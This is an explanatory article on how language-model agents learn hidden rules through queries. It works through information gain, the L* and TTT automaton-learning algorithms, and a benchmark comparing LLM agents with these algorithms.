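# Active information gathering by language-model agents: can they learn the rules of an unknown system through queries?

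## Learning an unknown system by asking it questions

Active information gathering means learning how a system works by choosing what to try on it and observing how it responds. Language-model agents, in which a language model picks actions and software carries them out, face this task whenever they encounter a game without instructions, a program without documentation or an experiment governed by a law they do not know.

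*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) contains 70 text games whose rules the player has to discover. In one of them, a machine takes strings of the letters a, b, c and d and returns yes or no according to a fixed rule. The agent may submit practice strings at no risk, and then it must classify eight new strings, losing a life for each mistake. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prints all twelve practice strings that one agent submitted on the puzzle's third level, together with the rule it was working with at each point.

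| Rule the agent was working with | Strings it then submitted | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | a: yes | The rule may involve a |
| The string ends in a | b, c, d, ab, ba: no | ba ends in a, so this rule is wrong |
| The string starts and ends in a | aa, aba, ac: yes | ac ends in c, so this rule is wrong |
| The string has more a's than b's | baa: yes; abba: no; cad: yes | All three answers agree with the rule |

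The machine is a *hidden system*, meaning the agent can observe its responses but not its inner rule. The *hidden rule* is the function, automaton, law or game mechanic that determines those responses. Here it requires more a's than b's. Each practice string is a *query*, an input or action that the agent chooses and the system responds to. The *query budget* is the maximum number of queries the agent may make. Each entry in the left-hand column of the table is a *hypothesis*, the agent's statement of the hidden rule at that point. A hypothesis can be a sentence, an automaton or, as in this run, a line of code that compares two letter counts.

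A *belief* is a probability distribution over the possible hidden rules, given the evidence so far. After nine queries, the count rule and the rule "starts with a and does not end in b" both fit every answer. An agent that considered only these two rules, and found them equally likely, would give each a probability of one half. The tenth query, baa, decides between them because the count rule predicts yes and the other rule predicts no.

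*Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (Geng, Arumugam and colleagues, 2025) defines the hidden system, or black box, as a function f* that turns a query x into a response y. The learner must work out f* from a list of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N). This definition covers the string machine, which always gives the same answer to the same string. Many systems also have a state that earlier actions change. Zeng and colleagues describe these with s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t), where the next state depends on the current state and the action taken. The agent doesn't know the transition function T or, in many games, the winning condition G. Its beliefs must then cover the current state as well as the rules. *Memento 3* (2026), a method in which a model writes the rules it infers into a rulebook, defines belief this way.

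### What a language-model agent is

A language model takes in text and produces text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a model on its own has no memory between calls and can request an action but cannot perform one. The text the model receives on each call is its *context*, which may include instructions, earlier queries and their answers, and saved notes. *Tools* are the operations the model can request, such as submitting a string to the machine or running code. The *harness* is the software around the model that assembles the context, carries out the requested operations, returns the results and calls the model again until the task ends. An *agent* is the model and its harness together. Usage varies somewhat, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for the tools and the code that connects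 them to the model.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that an agent's test score reflects the model and harness working together. If the harness drops the oldest answers from the context, the string puzzle becomes harder for the same model.

Within a single attempt, the agent can learn the machine's rule only from its context and whatever the harness saves for later contexts. What a model learned in training is stored in its *weights*, the strengths of the connections between its processing units. Developers normally freeze the weights when they release the model, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes. They may train a later version on user feedback, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* stresses that the deployed model does not learn while people talk to it. The frozen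 weights cannot already contain the rule someone has chosen for a new puzzle, although they may well contain habits that help with puzzles in general.

This leaves *in-context learning*, which is learning from the model's input with no change to its weights. In the familiar form, a prompt gives a few examples, such as abc becoming cba and cab becoming bac, and the model reverses the next string. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes this as inferring the rule that generated the examples and applying it to a new input. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) argues for extending the term to any context that improves later predictions, including cases where the model explores actively. The string puzzle is such a case, since the agent has to produce its own examples.

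What a model learns through queries does not last by itself. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, compare a deployed language model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but cannot form new long-term ones. Once the answer to ba leaves the context, the model loses it unless the harness has saved it somewhere the model can read.

A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. It spends more computation on intermediate steps, checking and comparing candidate answers (Raschka, *Components of A Coding Agent*). In the string puzzle, it could list several rules that fit the first nine answers and look for a string on which they disagree. The harness determines whether this reasoning is still available at the next query. *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?* (Menaged, Lior and colleagues, 2026)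 asks agents to identify a hidden finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a string letter by letter and accepts or rejects it. Its harness discards the reasoning after each query and keeps only the visible record. Battleday and colleagues' basic harness preserves the reasoning where the model's provider supports this. The two set-ups therefore place different demands on a model's memory, apart from any differences between the tasks.

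### The abilities behind a correct answer

To solve such a puzzle reliably, an agent has to choose informative queries, infer a rule from the answers, test the rule, keep track of the evidence and act on what it has learned. Menaged and colleagues give a similar list for their automata, with planning, reasoning, memory organisation and tool use. An agent can have some of these abilities and lack others, and the string machine is simple enough to show how.

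If the agent submits a, aa, aaa and so on, up to twelve a's, every answer is yes. Even if it reasons correctly about those answers, it cannot tell the count rule from "contains an a", "contains no b", or a machine that accepts everything, because its queries were poor. If an agent instead receives the twelve strings in the table but considers only the positions of letters, never how many there are, it has good evidence but fails to infer the rule.

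Testing is what the agent does once it has a candidate rule. An agent that stopped after nine queries with "starts with a and does not end in b" would have a rule that fit everything it had seen but was wrong. Querying any one of baa, abba and cad would have refuted it. An agent with poor record-keeping might instead return to "ends in a" long after the machine rejected ba, or query ba again.

An agent can also state the rule correctly but lose a life during the quiz because it miscounts the letters in dbdacb. Applying a known rule can be harder than counting letters. In a game with barriers and moving pieces, it can require planning a long sequence of moves, so an agent may understand the game and still lose.

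A score of five out of eight on the quiz could come from any of these faults. A perfect score can also come from a wrong rule, such as "more a's than b's, and at most one b". This rule agrees with all twelve practice answers. It also gives the right answer to all eight quiz strings in the run that Zeng and colleagues printed, because none of those strings has two or more b's and still more a's than b's. The single query aaabb would expose the mistake, because the machine accepts it and the narrower rule does not.

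For this reason some researchers add checks that isolate one ability. Menaged and colleagues give the answers that an unsuccessful agent collected to standard algorithms that infer an automaton from a fixed set of examples. They attribute the failure to the agent's reasoning if at least one algorithm recovers the hidden automaton, and to its queries if none does. Battleday and colleagues run a model a second time with a written description of each game's rules, so that it only has to play. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), a test of learning from experience in unfamiliar environments, has criteria for rule discovery separate from the game score.

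### Passive and active learning

In *passive learning*, the learner receives observations it did not choose, called passive data, while in *active learning* it chooses the queries. Geng and colleagues set up both versions of the same problem. In the passive version, the model sees randomly chosen queries with their responses and must state a hypothesis. In the active version, it starts with such a set, and in each round it may submit a new query, ask whether a query and the response it expects are a correct pair, or stop and give its conclusion.

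The string machine shows how much choosing queries can help. To separate the true rule from the "at most one b" version, an agent needs a string with at least two b's and more a's than b's. Of the 1,024 possible five-letter strings, only the 10 arrangements of three a's and two b's qualify. A passive learner that receives random five-letter strings would need about a hundred, on average, to get one of these. An active learner can submit aaabb immediately, if it thinks to. But an agent can also choose badly, and the one that submitted nothing but a's would probably have learned more from a dozen random strings.

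Many established tests of rule-finding are passive. The test-taker sees a few worked examples of a transformation and must give the result for a new input. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) contrasts its own tasks, in which agents can construct probes before making decisions, with earlier tests whose designers fixed the evidence beforehand. Battleday and colleagues argue that fixed demonstrations cleanly isolate the step from examples to rule, but cannot measure how well an agent chooses what to try next.

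### A hidden rule and a hidden item

Some tasks with queries require finding a *hidden item* under known rules rather than learning the rules themselves. In twenty questions, for example, the players know how the game works but not which object someone has in mind. Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built 474 games of this kind, in which the model receives the rules at the start and must find a hidden state through queries.

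Adding one sentence to the instructions would turn the string puzzle into a search of that kind. The sentence would tell the agent that the machine accepts strings with more of one letter than of another, and that it must find out which two letters. The agent could then list all twelve possibilities (four choices for the first letter, three for the second) before its first query. It could also calculate how useful a query would be. For example, the string aaabbc contains a different number of each letter, counting zero for d, so the machine would accept it under exactly six of the twelve possibilities, and either answer would rule out half of them. Expected information gain measures a query's usefulness as the average reduction in uncertainty it should bring.

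Without the extra sentence, the agent must come up with the candidate rules itself. It has to think of counting letters before it can choose a string to test a rule about counts. If it never thinks of the true rule, even an excellent strategy for narrowing down the candidates will leave it with a wrong one. We therefore learn much more from tests with hidden items about how well agents choose queries and use the answers than about how well they invent hypotheses.

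Finding a hidden item and learning a system's rule can overlap. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), an agent must find out how much weight a person gives to each attribute of a film, or which gates are inside an electronic device. The person's weights are much like a hidden item, since the agent is looking for a few numbers in a form it already knows. The gates are items too, but together they determine how the device responds to every input, so finding them all amounts to learning its rule.

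### Where the problem arises

Debugging and experimental science both involve learning about an unknown system by querying it. An engineer with a faulty device feeds it inputs, compares the outputs with what a suspected fault would produce, and picks the next input accordingly. In science, Geng and colleagues regard working out the mechanism behind a black box as a core part of discovery. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) studies the scientific case by giving an agent a fixed number of turns to experiment on an unknown system that changes over time. The agent may set the system's starting condition or disturb its parameters.

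The budget reflects a real constraint, because laboratory experiments take money and time. In unfamiliar software, a query may take little of either but still carry a risk. An agent can learn what an undocumented command does by running it, but the command may delete records.

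## What makes a query informative

When queries cost money or carry a risk, an agent should choose the ones whose answers will narrow down the hidden rule the most. How much an answer narrows it down depends on what the agent already believes.

Take a machine that accepts a whole number x from 1 to 8 if x is at least k, and otherwise rejects it. The agent knows the form of the rule but not the value of k, and it gives the eight possible values a probability of 1/8 each. After every answer it revises these probabilities with Bayes' rule:

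new belief in r ∝ old belief in r × p(y | r, x)

Here r is a candidate rule, x the query and y the answer. The last factor, the *likelihood*, is the probability of that answer if r were the true rule. The sign ∝ means the agent rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the machine rejects 4, the rules with k from 1 to 4 have a likelihood of 0 and drop out, while the probability of each of the other four rises to 1/4. *Leveraged Learning* (Chernowitz, 2026) describes this elimination as an extreme form of Bayes' rule. The surviving rules make up the *version space*. If the machine sometimes gives wrong answers, likelihoods lie between 0 and 1, so rules gain or lose probability without dropping out.

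### Expected information gain

*Entropy*, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, eight equally likely rules have 3 bits, and a certain outcome has none. The expected information gain of a query x is

EIG(x) = H[p(y | x)] − E_r H[p(y | r, x)]

The first term is the entropy of the answer as the agent predicts it from its whole belief. The second is the entropy the answer would still have, on average, if the agent knew the rule. Subtracting it removes any unpredictability that does not come from uncertainty about the rule. If the machine tossed a fair coin to choose its answer whenever it received the number 9, the agent could not predict that answer even if it knew the rule. Both terms would be 1 bit, so the agent would learn nothing from the query.

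*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, which trains a language model to imitate a program that computes this quantity, traces the method to 1956 work by the statistician Dennis Lindley.

In a deterministic system, the rule fixes the answer, so the second term is zero for every query and the best query is the one whose answer is hardest to predict. The values for the number machine are as follows.

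| Query | Probability that the machine accepts | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/8 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 2/8 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 3/8 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 4/8 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5/8 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 6/8 | 0.81 |
| 7 | 7/8 | 0.54 |
| 8 | 8/8 | 0 |

The machine accepts 8 whatever k is, so asking about 8 provides no information. Asking about 7 provides 0.54 bits on average. A rejection, which has a one-in-eight chance, would show that k is 8 and provide 3 bits. An acceptance would rule out only one of the eight rules and provide about 0.19 bits.

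An agent that starts with 4 and keeps choosing the best query always finds k in three queries. If k is 6, the machine rejects 4, which leaves 5 to 8. It then accepts 6, which leaves 5 and 6, and finally rejects 5. No strategy can guarantee success in two queries, because two yes-or-no answers have only four combinations and there are eight rules. An agent that tries 1, 2, 3 and so on could need seven queries.

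Errors in the machine's answers make each query less informative. If the machine gave the wrong answer one time in ten, the second term would be 0.47 bits, and the gain from asking about 4 would fall to 0.53 bits. Asking about 4 again could then be useful, whereas a deterministic machine would just give the same answer.

### How one answer settles others

Three queries are enough to predict the machine's response to all eight numbers, because the answers are linked. If the machine accepts 4, it must also accept 5, 6, 7 and 8.

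Without such a pattern, a machine could accept or reject each of the eight numbers independently of the others, giving 256 possible rules. If these rules are equally likely, each new query has an expected information gain of exactly 1 bit, the most a yes-or-no answer can provide on average. But the agent still has to make all eight queries to learn the rule, because it can't infer any answer from the others.

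To measure the difference, Chernowitz adds up the agent's uncertainty about the answer to each possible question and defines *leverage* as the expected fall in this total divided by the expected information received. For the machine without a pattern, leverage is 1. For the machine with a threshold, the total starts at about 5.6 bits, and asking about the number 4 reduces it to about 2.6. This first query provides 1 bit of information and reduces the total by about 3 bits, so its leverage is about 3.

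This depends on the agent's assumption that the rule is a threshold. If that assumption is wrong, the agent will draw wrong conclusions about numbers it never tried. The electronic device in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* poses a similar problem. The agent can make only 18 of the 24 possible queries, so it must deduce the other six answers from what it knows about the available gates.

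### Halving the possibilities

Ordinary binary search finds k by repeatedly cutting its range in half, which requires the candidates to be ordered. *Generalized binary search* works with any list of rules. The agent chooses the query for which the total probability of the rules that predict "yes" is as close as possible to one half. With deterministic yes-or-no answers, this is the same as maximising expected information gain. The string aaabbc in the letter-counting puzzle was such a query, because six of the twelve possible rules accepted it.

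When a query has more than two possible answers, it can divide the candidates into more than two groups. In one task in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, the hidden word is one of 40. Each guess receives a colour for each of its five letters, which allows up to 243 patterns. A good guess splits the candidate words into many small groups.

Sometimes no query splits the possibilities evenly. A lock that accepts a single string of 20 binary digits has 1,048,576 possible codes, and a wrong guess eliminates only one, so the first guess has an expected information gain of about 0.00002 bits. Dana Angluin (1988) proved in *Queries and Concept Learning* that with n digits any method may need 2ⁿ − 1 such queries in the worst case. Even a learner with the best possible strategy can make almost no progress if the available queries are uninformative.

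### Greedy choice and looking ahead

Maximising expected information gain is a *greedy* strategy, since it considers only the next answer. This can be a mistake.

Suppose a device has one of six equally likely faults and an engineer has time for two tests. Test A is positive for faults 1, 2 and 3, test B for faults 1 and 2, and test C for faults 2 and 3. Test A splits the faults evenly and yields 1 bit of information, against 0.92 for B or C, so a greedy engineer starts with A. If A is positive, B or C can separate one of the three remaining faults from the other two. If A is negative, neither test can tell faults 4, 5 and 6 apart. With this approach, the engineer names the right fault half the time. Running B and C instead would identify faults 1, 2 and 3 and leave only 4, 5 and 6 in doubt, for a success rate of two thirds. Test A is the most informative single test, but it largely duplicates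 what B and C would reveal together.

Looking two steps ahead would avoid this mistake but take more computation. With 100 possible queries and yes-or-no answers, the agent has to consider 100 first queries and, after either answer to each, 100 second queries, which makes 20,000 cases. Looking three steps ahead raises the total to four million.

Planning is also useful when the system's state changes. Opening a door in a game may teach the player nothing, because the door always opens, but the room behind it may hold everything worth testing. A greedy player would stay outside and keep making slightly informative moves.

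Expected information gain also does not depend on what the agent needs the information for. Suppose the agent only needs to find out whether the number machine accepts 7. Querying 7 is certain to answer this, even though its expected gain is only 0.54 bits, compared with 1 bit for querying 4. After querying 4, the agent will still not know whether the machine accepts 7 half the time.

### When the agent cannot list the rules

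All these calculations start from a list of possible rules with a probability for each, and such lists quickly become too long to use. A finite automaton with ten states and two letters has twenty transitions, each with ten possible destinations, and there are 1,024 ways to choose which states accept. That makes about 10²³ descriptions. Many of them are the same machine with its states renumbered, but removing the duplicates would still leave far too many to check one by one. If the rule can be any computer program, the list is infinite, and it is unclear what probabilities to start from.

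Angluin discusses a strategy that halves the list of surviving hypotheses with each query, and notes that keeping an explicit list is infeasible for most domains. One alternative is to use a sample of the surviving hypotheses, although a fair sample may be hard to draw. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* does something similar for its film task, where the weights have 100 million possible combinations. Its program keeps an approximate belief and estimates the information gain from 64 samples.

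Finite automata have enough structure that a learner can build the hidden automaton piece by piece from the answers, without listing the alternatives.

### Finite automata and the two kinds of query

A finite automaton consists of a finite set of states, an alphabet, a start state, a transition function and a set of accepting states. The transition function gives the next state for each state and letter. The automaton accepts a string if it begins in the start state, reads the string letter by letter, and ends in an accepting state.

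For example, an automaton with three states can accept exactly those strings of a's and b's in which the number of a's is divisible by three. Its states stand for the remainders 0, 1 and 2. Each a moves it to the next remainder, with 2 going back to 0, and each b leaves it where it is. Remainder 0 is both the start state and the only accepting state. The automaton therefore accepts bb and abaa but rejects aba.

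The set of strings an automaton accepts is its *language*. *Canonical Algebraic Generators in Automata Learning* (Zetzsche, 2023) explains that each such language has exactly one smallest automaton, apart from the names of the states, and this is the automaton the learner tries to find.

Two strings lead to the same state of the smallest automaton if, whatever string is appended to both, the automaton accepts both results or rejects both. The strings a and ab lead to the same state, but a and aa lead to different ones. The automaton rejects both a and aa, but appending an a to each gives aa, which it rejects, and aaa, which it accepts.

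*Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) introduced L*, an algorithm that finds the states by looking for such continuations. It puts two kinds of query to a source of answers called the *teacher*. In a membership query, the learner submits a string and the teacher says whether the hidden automaton accepts it. In an equivalence query, the learner submits a whole automaton, and the teacher either confirms that it matches the hidden one or returns a counterexample, a string that exactly one of the two automata accepts.

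### L* step by step

L* keeps its evidence in an *observation table*. Each row and column has a string as its label. An entry is 1 if the hidden automaton accepts the row string followed by the column string, and 0 otherwise. The upper rows represent the states found so far. The lower rows extend each upper row's string by one letter and show where the transitions lead.

*On Learning Nominal Automata with Binders* (2019) formally defines two properties that a learner's table must have before the learner can propose an automaton. The table is *closed* if every lower row has the same entries as some upper row, so each transition leads to a known state. It is *consistent* if any two upper rows with the same entries still match after the same letter is added to both, so no transition leads to two different states.

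For the divisible-by-three language, the learner starts with one upper row and one column, both for the empty string ε. It submits ε, a and b. The teacher accepts ε and b, because they contain zero a's and zero is divisible by three, and rejects a. The row for a matches no upper row, so the table is not closed. The learner moves a into the upper part and submits its extensions aa and ab. The teacher rejects both, so their rows match the row for a, and the table is closed and consistent.

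The two upper rows give a hypothesis with two states. The start state accepts, and reading b keeps the automaton there. Reading a moves it to the second state, which rejects and which it can never leave. This automaton accepts the strings that contain no a. It agrees with all five answers, but when the learner submits it as an equivalence query, the teacher replies with the counterexample aaa.

In the original algorithm, the learner then adds every prefix of the counterexample to the upper rows, a step that *A Categorical Framework for Learning Generalised Tree Automata* (2020) also sets out. Here the new upper rows are aa and aaa. After the learner fills in the corresponding lower rows, the table is closed but inconsistent. The rows for a and aa both contain a single 0, but appending the letter a to each gives aa, whose row contains a 0, and aaa, whose row contains a 1. The hypothesis had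 merged two states that this continuation distinguishes, so the learner adds a column for the letter a and fills it in.

| Part of the table | Row | Column ε | Column a | State (remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | ε | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Upper | a | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Upper | aa | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Upper | aaa | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower | b | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower | ab | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lower | aab | 0 | 1 | 2 |
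| Lower | aaaa | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lower | aaab | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The upper rows now show three different patterns, and the table is closed and consistent. The learner builds the three-state automaton from it, and the second equivalence query confirms it. The run takes thirteen membership queries and two equivalence queries, if the learner doesn't query aaa, whose answer it already has from the counterexample.

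### Query bounds and the TTT algorithm

Adding every prefix of a counterexample is wasteful. The University of Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* use a later version of L* that searches for the one place where the hypothesis went wrong. To find it, the learner replaces the beginning of the counterexample with the label of the state the hypothesis reaches after reading it, and checks whether the answer stays the same.

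In the example, the hypothesis reaches the state labeled a after the first letter of aaa, so replacing that letter with the label changes nothing. After two letters the hypothesis is still in that state, so the learner replaces aa with a. This gives aa, which the teacher rejects. The mistake must therefore lie in the second step. The string aa needs its own state, and the remaining letter a is the continuation that proves it. In a long counterexample, binary search finds such a place quickly. This version needs ten membership queries for the divisible-by-three language instead of thirteen. Another variation, which Zetzsche uses, adds the endings of the counterexample as columns, which makes the consistency check unnecessary.

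Let n be the number of states in the smallest automaton, |Σ| the number of letters and m the length of the longest counterexample. Both versions need at most n equivalence queries. *Model Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, gives an upper bound of O(|Σ|mn²) membership queries for the original algorithm, where O means "up to a constant factor". The Oxford notes prove a bound of n²(1 + |Σ|) + n log m for the version with binary search, and *Active Learning for Sound Negotiations* (2021) states a bound of the same order.

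The difference matters when counterexamples are long. With ten states, a two-letter alphabet and a 1,000-letter counterexample, the later bound is about 400 membership queries, while the expression for the original algorithm gives 200,000 before the constant factor. But according to *Model Learning*, the original algorithm gathers more information with its extra queries, and so tends to propose fewer false hypotheses.

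Even the later version can store long, repetitive strings. In *The TTT Algorithm*, Isberner, Howar and Steffen (2014) give the example of a file that a program can write to only if an earlier command made it writable. A counterexample may contain many operations that open, read and close the file before and after that command. If the learner stores the end of the counterexample as a column, it must repeat the irrelevant operations in every later test that uses the column.

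TTT replaces the table, which requires an answer for every combination of row and column, with a *discrimination tree*. Each branching point in the tree holds a continuation that separates some states from others. To find out which state a string leads to, the learner starts at the top and follows the branch that matches each answer, so it makes only the queries that help to tell states apart.

TTT also shortens the continuations. In Isberner and colleagues' example, the hidden automaton counts a's and ignores b's, and the counterexample is bbbaaabbb. TTT first takes the continuation aabbb from it, then later replaces that with a and aa. Shortening them keeps the growth in TTT's memory use linear, which is the best possible. *Learnlib 10 Years Later* (2025) describes two newer algorithms that develop the same idea.

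Such savings are limited because any algorithm needs enough information to single out one of exponentially many automata, as Fica and Otop (2025) point out in *Active Automata Learning with Advice*. They therefore give the learner facts about the system in advance. For example, a learner that knew b's never matter in the divisible-by-three language could work out six of the ten answers without asking.

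### Why L* needs both kinds of query

Membership queries alone can never prove that a hypothesis is right, because infinitely many automaton languages agree with any finite set of answers (lecture notes, University of Warsaw). After the thirteen answers in the example, the hidden automaton could still differ from the hypothesis on some string of a hundred letters.

Knowing the number of states makes the task finite but not efficient. The lock with a 20-digit code is an automaton with only 22 states, yet finding the code by membership queries can take over a million attempts. A single equivalence query is enough if the learner proposes an automaton that rejects everything, because the only possible counterexample is the code.

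A learner that uses only equivalence queries can eventually succeed by proposing every automaton in turn. But Angluin proved in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* (1990) that no algorithm can learn all finite automata this way in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the automaton's size and the length of the counterexamples. This is because the teacher may always choose the least helpful counterexample.

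For each n, Angluin constructs a family of nⁿ languages, each of which has an automaton with just 3n² + 2 states. If n is large enough, any automaton of polynomial size that the learner proposes either rejects a string that belongs to every language in the family or accepts a string that belongs to at most a fraction (3/4)ⁿ of them. The teacher can return that string as a counterexample, which rules out no languages in the first case and at most that fraction in the second. For n = 50 the fraction is less than one in a million, so the learner can make a great many proposals and still have most of the family left.

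Angluin calls such strings *approximate fingerprints*. *On the Power of Equivalence Queries* (Gavaldà, 1994) showed that any class of rules without them can be learned with only polynomially many equivalence queries.

L* avoids both problems by combining equivalence and membership queries. A counterexample shows that the hypothesis is wrong somewhere, and membership queries then locate the error, even if the counterexample was unhelpful.

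### Learning without a perfect teacher

Someone investigating a real program can usually run it on any input, which is a membership query. Equivalence queries are harder to answer. Fica and Otop note that no general procedure can decide whether a program and an automaton behave identically, so people approximate the answer by testing.

Angluin replaces equivalence queries with tests on random strings. In place of the i-th query, the learner draws at least (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2) strings and checks its hypothesis on each. Any disagreement serves as a counterexample, and if there is none, the learner stops. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final hypothesis is then wrong on at most a fraction ε of strings from the same source. For 1% error and 95% confidence, the learner needs 369 strings for the first equivalence query and 439 for the second.

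The guarantee does not cover rare but important strings. A learner that tests random codes on the 20-digit lock will almost certainly conclude that it never opens. This conclusion is correct for all but one code in a million, but it doesn't help anyone open the lock. Isberner and colleagues describe the same danger in their file example, where a model that leaves out writing can go a long time without a counterexample if programs mostly read.

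L* and its successors require the learner to know which operations are available and to be able to observe the response to each query. The system must also behave deterministically, and the learner must be able to reset it so that one query doesn't affect the next. A game that continues after a bad move can't be reset this way, and neither can an experiment that uses up its sample.

Real systems often give more than a yes or no. Fernando, Rubin and Gopinath (2025), in *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries*, observe that many programs that check the format of their input also reveal whether a rejected string could become valid if more characters were added. They modified L* to use this information and proved that the modified version needs fewer queries for any language in which some strings can't be made valid by adding characters. If the lock gave such answers,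 a learner could find the code one digit at a time, in at most 20 queries.

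## Planning queries to identify a hidden automaton

Hidden automata are a good test of how well a language-model agent plans its queries, because the algorithms L* and TTT always find the automaton and we can count the queries they use. In June 2026, Menaged and colleagues gave six models the same task, with the same two kinds of query that the algorithms use.

### How the test works

The researchers generated 80 random automata that read the letters a and b, with 20 in each of four size bands (2–3, 4–5, 6–7 and 8–9 states). On average, these automata accept about half of all strings, so an agent can't do well by assuming the answer is always no.

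At each step, the agent makes exactly one query and may write nothing else. It submits either a string or a complete automaton, written as lists of states and transitions. The agent succeeds if it submits a correct automaton within twice the number of steps that the better of L* and TTT needs on the same automaton.

The difficulty also depends on which counterexamples the teacher chooses. In this test, the teacher returns a string on which the proposed and hidden automata disagree, at most three letters longer than the shortest such string, so the agents never receive the very long counterexamples that make L* inefficient in the worst case. The choice looks random but is always the same for the same pair of automata.

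### Four learners on one automaton

Menaged and colleagues list the queries that two models and the two algorithms used to identify a two-state automaton, which accepts every string with at least one b. In the table, quotation marks show a proposed automaton, followed by the teacher's counterexample or confirmation. The other entries are membership queries.

| Step | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Llama 3.3 70B | L* | TTT |
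|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "no strings": bba | ε: no | b: yes | ε: no |
| 2 | "all strings": aaa | a: no | a: no | "no strings": bba |
| 3 | "contains b": correct | b: yes | ε: no | bba: yes |
| 4 | | bb: yes | bb: yes | ba: yes |
| 5 | | ab: yes | ba: yes | a: no |
| 6 | | ba: yes | "contains b": correct | b: yes |
| 7 | | "all except ε": aa | | aa: no |
| 8 | | aa: no | | baa: yes |
| 9 | | "contains b": correct | | "contains b": correct |

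Gemini's first two proposals gave it one string that the automaton accepts and one that it rejects. Only two automata with two states fit both answers. One accepts every string that contains a b. The other accepts a string with no b if it has an even number of a's, and a string with a b if an odd number of a's follow the last b. Gemini proposed the first rule, which is simpler, and it was correct.

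At step 7, Llama proposed that the automaton accepts everything except the empty string, although the teacher had rejected the string a at step 2. It then submitted aa, whose answer it could already deduce from the counterexample.

Gemini finished in half as many steps as L* when each proposal counted as one step. With a real program, an agent using Angluin's method would have to check each proposal on hundreds of random strings. L* would then take fewer steps than Gemini, because it needed only one proposal.

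### Success rates and query counts

Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 85% of the automata with 4–5 states (17 of 20). Gemini 3 Flash, which reasoned at only some steps, identified 15%. GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B solved none with four or more states. At 8–9 states, no model exceeded 25%, while L* and TTT solved every automaton in the test.

With 20 automata per band, these percentages are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 95% for 17 successes, and from about 11% to 47% for five. So the sharp fall from small to large automata is real, but the test can't reliably rank two models with similar scores.

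When Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on automata with 8–9 states, it used about 45.8% more queries than TTT. This average covers at most five runs, since the success rate was no higher than 25%. It also excludes every run that exceeded the budget, so all the runs it includes used at most twice as many queries as TTT, and the true gap is probably larger.

The size of the query budget matters much more for some models than for others. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 55% with twice as many queries as the better algorithm used, but would have solved nothing with only as many. Some of its remaining failures may therefore come from slow progress, and it might have avoided them with three or four times the algorithm's count. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained much less from the larger budget.

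Large random automata are hard to identify partly because there are so many of them. There are roughly 10¹⁵ different automata with nine states and two letters, so an agent that used only membership queries would need about 50 answers even if each one halved the possibilities. Most of these automata also have no short description, so guessing a simple rule like "contains b" after two examples, which works well for a simple automaton, is unlikely to work for them.

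### Too little evidence, or evidence not used

To separate poor reasoning from poor queries, Menaged and colleagues ran three passive learning algorithms (RPNI, EDSM and Blue-Fringe) on the answers from each failed run. They counted a run as a reasoning failure if any of the three recovered the hidden automaton, and as a planning failure if none did. All six models had failures of both kinds. Planning failures made up most of the weaker models' failures and a smaller share of the stronger models' failures.

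But the evidence may have been sufficient even if all three algorithms fail. They start from a tree-shaped automaton that reproduces the observed strings and then merge its states, keeping a merge if the result still agrees with all the answers. They make these merges one at a time and don't go back to try other combinations, so an early merge can lead to the wrong automaton.

Suppose an agent has learned that the "contains b" automaton accepts bba and rejects aaa and ε. No other automaton with one or two states fits these three answers. But RPNI, in its original form, builds its tree from the accepted string alone, as a chain of states for ε, b, bb and bba. It first merges the state for b with the start state, because this is consistent with all three answers. It ends with the wrong automaton, which accepts any number of b's followed by a single a. EDSM, which prefers the merges with the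 most support in the data, finds the correct automaton from the same three answers.

Using three algorithms makes such errors less likely but can't exclude them, so some of the planning failures may have been failures of reasoning. The opposite error is also possible, because without the answer for ε, two automata of the same size fit the evidence, and an algorithm might pick the right one by luck. The researchers would then count the agent's failure to guess as a failure of reasoning. A stricter test would search for another automaton, no larger than the hidden one, that fits all the answers. If none exists, the evidence was sufficient for a learner that prefers small automata.

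Even a perfect version of this test would not fully separate planning from reasoning, because an agent chooses each query based on what it has concluded so far. If it draws a wrong conclusion at step 10, it may spend the next 20 queries on uninformative strings. The test would record a planning failure, although the cause was a reasoning error.

Some of the reasoning failures may also be errors in writing down the automaton. In *Beyond Memorization*, Shelat, Raval and colleagues asked models to construct automata from given languages, without queries. The models got 84–90% right on problems from public sources, but their accuracy dropped sharply on new ones. An agent in the query test could work out the rule and still get one of eighteen transitions wrong when writing it down.

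### Queries that could not help

Menaged and colleagues also counted *non-informative* queries. A membership query is non-informative if the agent has already submitted the same string. An equivalence query is non-informative if it repeats an earlier proposal or contradicts an answer the agent already has. These queries became more common as runs went on. After about 60 steps, they made up about 20% of queries even for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the most consistent model, while the classical algorithms never made any.

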